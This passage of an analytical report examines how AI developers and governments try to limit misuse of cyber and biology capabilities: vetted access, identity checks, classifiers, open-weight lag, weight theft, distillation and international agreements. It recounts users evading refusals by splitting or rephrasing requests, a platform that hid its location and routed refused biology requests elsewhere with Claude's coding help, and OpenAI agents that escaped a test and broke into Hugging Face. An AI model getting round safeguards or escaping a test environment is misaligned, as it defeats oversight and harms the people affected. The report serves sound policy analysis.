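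OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, so honest users had to wait for a better model. Testing also leaves out some dangers. For example, the US government's agreements with AI laboratories do not cover ordinary bombs.

Another weakness is that producers evaluate their own models. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models.

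### Deciding whom to admit

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and kept it from everyone else. By June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software is so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

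Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough to offer such abilities to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and gave vetted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The public release is more consistent with that statement than it looks, because Fable's safeguards block most of the risky work for everybody instead of trying to tell good hackers from bad ones.

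OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot of vetted access that the company had begun in February. Anthropic and OpenAI now both sort applicants into tiers. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and from OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, its suite of security products.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals |
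| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking repairs | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and research on flaws | Organisations |

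Users may need more than one approval, depending on the model. In late November 2026, a security worker with Blue approval got fewer refusals from Astra only if his organisation also had Red approval. OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, required another approval on top of Red.

Vetting keeps out people who can't show that they do security work, but it also burdens small firms. A testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applicants within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. The model may still block permitted work by approved users.

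Defenders who are not admitted at all lose the most. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced abilities. One way to reach more of them is to sell the model's results without giving access to the model. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 would run inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs.

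Someone with a good professional record can still have bad intentions. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Criminals can also steal an approved user's access. Anthropic therefore requires approved organisations to replace their digital keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

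Mythos and Fable were nearly absent from the misuse that Anthropic reported in September. This is only weak evidence that restricted release works, because Mythos had few users and Fable was available to the public for only about two of the nine months covered.

### Who decides?

The companies choose who gets access, but the US government has a growing say. Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier with the government. Anthropic alone can decide to withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

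OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI chose the organisations with the most to protect or the ones likely to spend the most. OpenAI says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access, but according to Fortune it sees security sales as a critical source of revenue.

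On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the order. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

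Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over these models a "kill switch". A European power company that relied on Mythos to find flaws in its systems could lose access overnight because of a decision its own government had no part in.

### Identity checks and regional blocks

Anyone who applies to Anthropic's programme as an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Checks like these make it harder to return after a ban, because a new passport is more difficult to get than a new email address. Anthropic can also demand identification when an account appears to be reselling Claude or operating from a country where the company does not offer it. It bans accounts that fail the check.

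Identity checks require honest users to give up some privacy. When Anthropic introduced them in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users worried their data might be stored and used for other purposes. According to Anthropic, an outside company called Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic sets the rules for their use. People who have only digital identification can't pass the checks, because Anthropic doesn't accept it.

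An identity check does not stop someone from buying access through a person who has already passed. It also does not reveal what a person intends. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, would presumably have passed such a check.

Producers can block connections that appear to come from certain countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, among others, and the block probably deters many casual users there. It has not stopped determined users, who disguise their location. A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

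Regional blocks also shut out people with harmless purposes. Because the blocks depend on location, they can't enforce a rule about nationality. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Fable did not return until 1 July.

### Refusals and classifiers

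In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about four-fifths fewer got through. However, real attackers may try something the company has not thought of. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

Refusals work best when a request is openly malicious. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from the Iranian user who built malware aimed at people inside Iran. It was less consistent when he broke the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless. Claude also refused to write a report for a Chinese police unit's work suppressing dissent, but complied when the user tried again.

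Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, can block an answer even when the main model would have given it. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets just past the boundary still receives only harmless help. The company made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The export order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming. If Anthropic's tests are right, programmers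 put up with these interruptions to keep attackers from something they could get from other models.

Average scores can hide how often safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3. Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards. A typical scientist would hardly notice the difference, but someone who studies dangerous viruses or defends networks may meet refusals every day. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

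### When offenders are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if very few users are malicious. Suppose a service has 10 million users and 1 in 100,000 is malicious, which makes 100 people. A detector catches 99 per cent of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones (all invented figures). It catches 99 of the 100, but it also flags about 10,000 honest users. The share of flags that are right is

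$$\frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 in 100. If the company banned everyone it flagged, it would lose about a hundred honest users for every malicious one. If its staff spent ten minutes on each flag instead, they would need about 1,700 hours.

Catching the last malicious user would barely change this ratio. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of honest users, about 1 flag in 11 would be right. A second check with the original accuracy, applied only to flagged users, would leave 98 malicious users and 10 honest ones if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because if the first check wrongly flags a vaccine researcher, the second probably will too.

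A low error rate per request can still mean a high error rate per user. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, an honest user who sent 1,000 of them would have about a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

A producer can allow for this by responding mildly to a single flag. When Fable's classifiers block a request, for instance, the user gets an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 and keeps his account. The company can reserve investigations and bans for cases with more evidence.

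### Monitoring across sessions

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single request. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on dating apps. The profiles had exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and each exchange looked like ordinary role play. The Yemeni rocket cell spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed its purpose. A Russian buying goods for defence customers in breach of European trade controls mostly asked for price enquiries and tender documents, which any purchasing clerk might need.

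To detect such patterns, a producer has to keep records of conversations and examine them together. Anthropic stores conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days by default. A law firm or hospital can thus end up leaving its clients' or patients' secrets with another company. Many businesses therefore want zero data retention, where the producer keeps no record of their conversations. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the records on systems they control, where automated checks can still run.

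Monitoring can still come too late, as it did in the Government Accountability Office's covert test. It also works poorly against users who spread their work across several companies, because each company sees only part of it.

### The virologists' platform

One of Anthropic's five biology cases shows how these controls work together and how a determined operator got around them. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to study how it might spread more easily and evade immunity. Mosquitoes spread the virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they would do the work at a military research institute.

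The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with these requests, but Anthropic investigated anyway because the combination of subject and institute worried it. It found that the requests came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised its location and reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic had no record of its users' conversations.

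The platform's developers also used Claude to build it, getting access through unofficial resellers and fake accounts. They knew that refusals annoyed their customers, so they added a feature that sent a competitor's model any requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned every account it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden its location, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists, meanwhile, kept accessing Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

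By then the platform sent sensitive biology requests to models with looser safeguards. The developers wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers described the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also progressed, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account because the company withholds the names, and it has an interest in saying that competitors' safeguards are weaker. But the account is also unflattering to Anthropic, since the operator repeatedly returned to Claude and got some of his access through Anthropic's own business partners. The classifier kept blocking requests on the most dangerous subjects on Claude throughout, but the ban hardly slowed the platform.

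### Why one company's controls are not enough

When a producer blocks a user from its model, he loses only the advantage that model has over the best one he can still use. Suppose, with invented figures, that company A's model would save a team of scientists ten weeks, company B's would save them eight, and the best model without safeguards would save them three. If only A refuses to help, the team can switch to B's model and loses two weeks of the time it would have saved. If B also refuses, the team loses seven.

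One company's controls can therefore push users elsewhere, much as one country's security can push attackers towards another. Anthropic saw this when the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of American models. Zhipu gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

Companies can narrow the difference by warning one another. If Anthropic tells a competitor which accounts belong to a reseller, the competitor can close the reseller's accounts on its own service. But if only 1 flag in 100 is right and companies exchange flags without investigating them first, one company's mistake could lock an honest user out of several services. Warnings about failed safeguards need confidential channels, because attackers could learn from them too. The Accountability Office left the prompts and methods it had used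 out of its public report, according to MeriTalk.

Anthropic's warning to other companies did not stop the virologists' platform. Weeks later, the platform's operator could still find models that would answer the requests Claude refused. Competitors can act on a warning but do not have to, and a company that refuses more requests than its competitors may lose honest customers to them.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for rating the severity of techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Their draft scores each technique on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon researchers' technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work.

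A common scale would help companies agree on which failures to fix first. It would not make them refuse the same requests, and even if every hosted service refused a user's request, the user could still download an open-weight model.

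## Can the spread be stopped once models can be copied?

Refusals, identity checks and bans work only while the producer runs the model. If the producer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, other people can run the model without these controls. A competitor can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation.

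### Why a producer cannot take a release back

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the producer can't screen or monitor how the copy is used, and can't recall it. The copy is still trained to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute.

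In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, two open-weight models had their safeguards removed. One then complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with 100 per cent. But a model that never refuses can still give poor advice, so the danger also depends on how capable open models are.

### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model, one whose weights are private, first scored as high. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with an index that combines many tests and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its estimate the previous October was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

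AISI tested the hacking skills of two Chinese models. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it did as well as the best closed models from February, but on longer simulated attacks it was only as good as one from the previous November. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the long attacks. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

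The gap may since have stopped narrowing. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match them. In October Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in hacking skill, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the gap has widened.

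A lag in months is also a poor guide to what a model still can't do. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average and finished it once in ten tries, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

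Kimi K3 would therefore be little help against a well-protected browser. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

These results do not show how far open models trail in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that finding concerns its safeguards, not its ability in biology. The estimates of the general gap are also uncertain. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the true lag would be closer to eight months.

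### What a few months are worth

Controls on hosted models delay the spread of a capability by months, which helps only to the extent that defenders use the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Most copies of Firefox update automatically, so fixes reach users quickly, but a hospital scanner may not get an update for years.

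Suppose defenders repair a share $m$ of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, and attackers get the capability from an open model after $L$ months. The share still vulnerable at that point is

$$(1-m)^L$$

Faster repair can matter more than a longer delay, as an invented example shows. If defenders repair 10 per cent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month and the lag before the open model arrives is five months, 59 per cent of systems are still vulnerable when it arrives. Doubling the lag to ten months cuts this to 35 per cent, while keeping the lag at five months and repairing 40 per cent a month cuts it to 8 per cent.

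Security fixes can also help attackers when they are published before users receive them. In late October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model about half a year behind the best closed ones, had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Some victims can't use the extra months. A software patch can't protect Malians from their own intelligence service, for example. Six months is also too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine against most new pathogens, though a government could use it to tighten checks on laboratory suppliers.

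Attackers without powerful computers have to wait longer for frontier capabilities than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the performance of frontier models.

### The case for open models

Supporters of open models see it as an advantage that nobody can withdraw them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, the company switched Fable off for everyone. A European bank running an open model on its own servers would have been unaffected. AISI warns about misuse, but it also values open models as a dependable base that no provider can change.

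The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. Cato, a libertarian think tank, sees open models as protection against government interference with access to information. American law may also limit such restrictions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

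Others say openness improves security. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, says that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, which also lets people fix them. Such fixes work well for ordinary software, because the owner of a flawed program wants the repaired version, but they work less well for a model's missing safeguards, because an attacker can keep using the old version.

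In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used one such model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face had no access to a capable enough closed model. Vetted access to a hosted model could also have worked, but a company under attack can't wait days for approval.

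Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that this is overstated because hospitals cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. His objection to publishing dangerous capabilities would still allow most models to be published. The hard cases are models like GLM-5.2, whose potentially dangerous hacking skills also made it useful to Hugging Face.

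Both sides have money at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to them. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but commercial considerations matter too. A company's warning can serve its interests and still be correct, which is a good reason to rely on tests by government institutes that don't sell models.

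### Chinese producers begin to hold back

China's policy on open release has become more cautious. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that China must encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for security and control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance these aims.

In October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, citing as one reason the danger that non-state actors could attack critical infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft would restrict exports of core technology, including weights, for models that were trained on sensitive data and have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and for models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such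 as performance.

The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and provides for simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports that involve open-source AI. It might therefore leave many open releases unrestricted. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register the exports the draft covers, which gives officials better information for deciding what to license.

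Chinese companies have started restricting their models before the proposed export rules are final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. Z.ai was less restrictive with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks gives defenders much less time than the months by which open models lag behind closed ones.

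In the United States, the White House's voluntary scheme for testing frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the model never learns it and can't be prompted to reveal it. That gap in its knowledge remains after someone downloads the model, but trained refusals may be lost the first time someone modifies it.

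The best public evidence comes from biology. In August 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with other built-in safeguards, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a user with a library of papers, or an agent that can search the web, could supply some of what the filter removed.

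Filtering training data is probably harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on a few biological viruses and still have a good general assistant, but a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". Ding and Anderson mention no independent test of how much ability Tencent and Moonshot removed, or of whether users could train it back in.

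### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model gets its full abilities at once. The producer may not notice the theft, and defenders who don't know about it have no reason to hurry. If the thief then posts the weights online, anyone can download them. Something similar happened in 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its first Llama model and someone leaked it to the public within about a week.

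RAND, the US research institute, set out five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the strongest attackers a producer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the producer should be able to stop | Assumed budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
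| 4 | Leading state hacking units, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that none would without help from governments. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended only level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had built protection against criminals, hacktivists and most insiders, but not against the most sophisticated attackers, such as some states. That protection is closest to level 3. Outsiders have few ways to check these claims, though the criminal group that tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model failed.

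One of Anthropic's measures against theft limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second. The limit gives the company's staff more time to notice a thief who has already got in.

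Security at level 3 would make theft by terrorists or ordinary criminals unlikely, but it would protect much less well against a repressive government with a good spy agency. Such a government could keep the stolen model to itself or share it with an armed group it supports.

### Distillation

AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation makes the spread of AI harder to control when someone uses it to copy another company's model against that company's rules. The copy can have the original's skills without its refusals, and whoever made it can publish the weights.

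In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to copy its models. Anthropic's September report treated this kind of copying, called distillation, as a separate category of harm alongside fraud and surveillance, and included a case in which Zhipu tried to copy American models' hacking skills.

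These companies are accusing competitors, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Even if true, the accusations don't show how much the copying helped. A company that copies a model still needs a strong model of its own to train, as well as chips and skilled staff.

Safeguards on a hosted model may limit what others can learn by copying it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if Moonshot had distilled hosted models that refused to write attacks, because the refusals would contain no attacks to learn from. If so, refusals on hosted models also slow the spread of hacking skills to open models, unless the copier uses a hosted model with weaker safeguards, as Zhipu did.

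### Chips and cloud customers

Governments can also restrict the computing power that AI needs. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, but it has changed the limits repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip that the rules had blocked, in return for a share of the revenue. The following month the commerce department began to consider such sales case by case. Members of both parties in Congress want tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and OpenAI supports them, according to Tom's Hardware.

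Chip limits mostly affect companies that train models, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, while running a published one takes far fewer. A model with 2 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit in the memory of about 15 H200s, and a gang can rent that many by the hour. Tighter export limits might therefore delay the next open Chinese model but would do little about those already downloaded. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints.

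Checks on cloud customers could cover people who rent chips. In January 2024 the US commerce department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and report those who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by the end of 2025. Because the reporting duty would apply only to training, it would miss a gang that only runs a finished model. To catch the gang, a cloud company would have to inspect what customers do on the machines they rent, but hospitals and banks pay for cloud services partly on the understanding that nobody does this. Resellers could also hide the real customer, as they do for hosted models.

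### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders does not depend on controlling AI. A supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins and, if it finds a match, checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want that DNA. The screening is the same whether the customer got the plan from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook.

In the earlier invented example, AI raised a group's overall chance of success with a biological weapon from one in 200 to one in 40. If screening cut the chance of getting the materials from 50 to 10 per cent, the overall chance would fall back to one in 200, even with a perfect AI adviser.

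Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but a customer refused by one company may find another that doesn't screen. AI can also weaken screening. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that the software suppliers used had missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers ran these tests on computers and made none of the proteins. Screening also doesn't stop chemical attacks, or attacks by someone who already has access to a pathogen, as the FBI believed the 2001 anthrax attacker did.

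### A strategy modelled on nuclear weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, combine several of these measures into one plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that even rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. (A separate part of the plan, which has drawn much of the criticism, would have great powers deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.)

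One proposal for limiting the spread of AI is modeled on controls over weapons of mass destruction. Governments already restrict uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Under the proposal, they would also track advanced AI chips, using inventories, shipment checks and chips that report their own location. AI companies would guard their model weights as states guard weapons secrets, and would detect and refuse malicious requests, as DNA suppliers do with dangerous orders.

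The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for models, because chips are physical and only a few companies can make the best ones. A company that publishes a model's weights still has them, unlike a state that gives away uranium, and anyone can download a copy. None of the plan's three measures can recover those copies, so the plan depends on producers choosing not to publish dangerous models. Since Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it in March 2025, Chinese companies have published models only months behind the frontier.

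Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to nonproliferation as a general approach to AI. In a 2025 essay they argued that governments would find it hard to enforce, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. They also warned that it would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society badly prepared if a control failed. They would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target, for example by using AI to find software flaws and by improving defences against disease.

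Their objection is strongest for hacking, where open models are months behind the best closed ones and defenders can repair software in that time if they have the staff and money. It is weaker for biology, because nobody can immunize a population against a new pathogen in a month. Even a society that focused entirely on resilience would want DNA suppliers to check their orders.

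## Could states with unequal stakes agree on controls?

A DNA supplier that checks its orders does little good if the customer can buy from a foreign supplier that doesn't, and AI producers have the same problem. If dangerous capabilities became harder to get, every country would be safer, including those that had done nothing to help. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that states and companies may spend too little on safety because they can benefit from what others spend.

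### The weakest link

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each citizen builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so a citizen who builds higher than his neighbours wastes his effort. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies this weakest-link reasoning to disease. Smallpox had to disappear everywhere before every country could safely stop vaccinating, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

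The least careful AI producer can undo other producers' controls if its models are good enough. If American companies' models refuse to help with an attack but a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers will use the Chinese model. The same applies with the countries reversed. A careless producer whose models are a year behind does less damage. An agreement therefore depends much more on the few states near the frontier than on everyone else.

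Weakest-link problems are in one respect easier to solve than climate change. A country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little whatever others do, so each is tempted to leave the cutting to others. On Hirshleifer's island, a citizen who neglects his wall gets flooded along with everyone else, so he has a reason to maintain it.

### An agreement between two producers

Suppose, with invented figures, that two states produce all the most capable models and that adopting controls would cost each of them 50. Each gains 60 if both adopt controls, but only 5 if just one does, because attackers switch to the other state's models. The table gives the first state's net result in each case, followed by the second's.

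| | Second state controls | Second state shirks |
|---|---|---|
| First state controls | 10, 10 | −45, 5 |
| First state shirks | 5, −45 | 0, 0 |

If the second state complies, the first gets 10 by complying and 5 by shirking. The second faces the same choice, so an agreement holds once each trusts the other to comply, even if nobody punishes shirking. But a state that adopts controls alone loses 45, so if each expects the other to shirk, both will.

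The agreement requires a lot of trust. If the first state thinks that the second will comply with probability $q$, it should comply only if

$$60q + 5(1-q) - 50 > 5q$$

which means that $q$ must be above 0.9. A state that was 80 per cent sure of its rival would still do better to shirk. Anything that makes compliance easier to check, such as shared test results, could therefore matter as much as the promise itself. Extra producers make agreement harder. If five producers each had a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of one another, all five would comply only 59 per cent of the time.

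Commercial rivalry can break the agreement even when the states trust each other completely. If shirking also won a state customers worth 10 from its more careful rival, the state would get 15 in total, more than the 10 it gets by complying.

Unequal exposure causes a different problem. If attackers rarely target the second state, it might gain only 30 when both comply. After paying 50 for controls, it would be 20 worse off, but it would still gain 5 if it shirked while the first state complied. It would therefore need more than 25 in payment or pressure to comply. The first state's net gain from the agreement is 10, so even if it handed over all of that, other countries that suffer from misuse would have to supply more than 15.

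These controls would cost the two producers 100 in total and bring them only 90, so the controls are worthwhile only because of the harm they prevent elsewhere. If 40 exposed countries each gained 1, they could cover the missing 15 for less than half a unit each, but each would prefer the other 39 to pay.

Countries with unequal stakes have cooperated before. The United States had been free of smallpox for years when it helped pay to eradicate the disease abroad, and it soon recovered the money because it no longer had to vaccinate its own people. Smallpox was an easier case, though, because no country made money from spreading it.

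States can pressure others to accept controls instead of paying them, but a large producer can push back. When Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### What supplier clubs achieved

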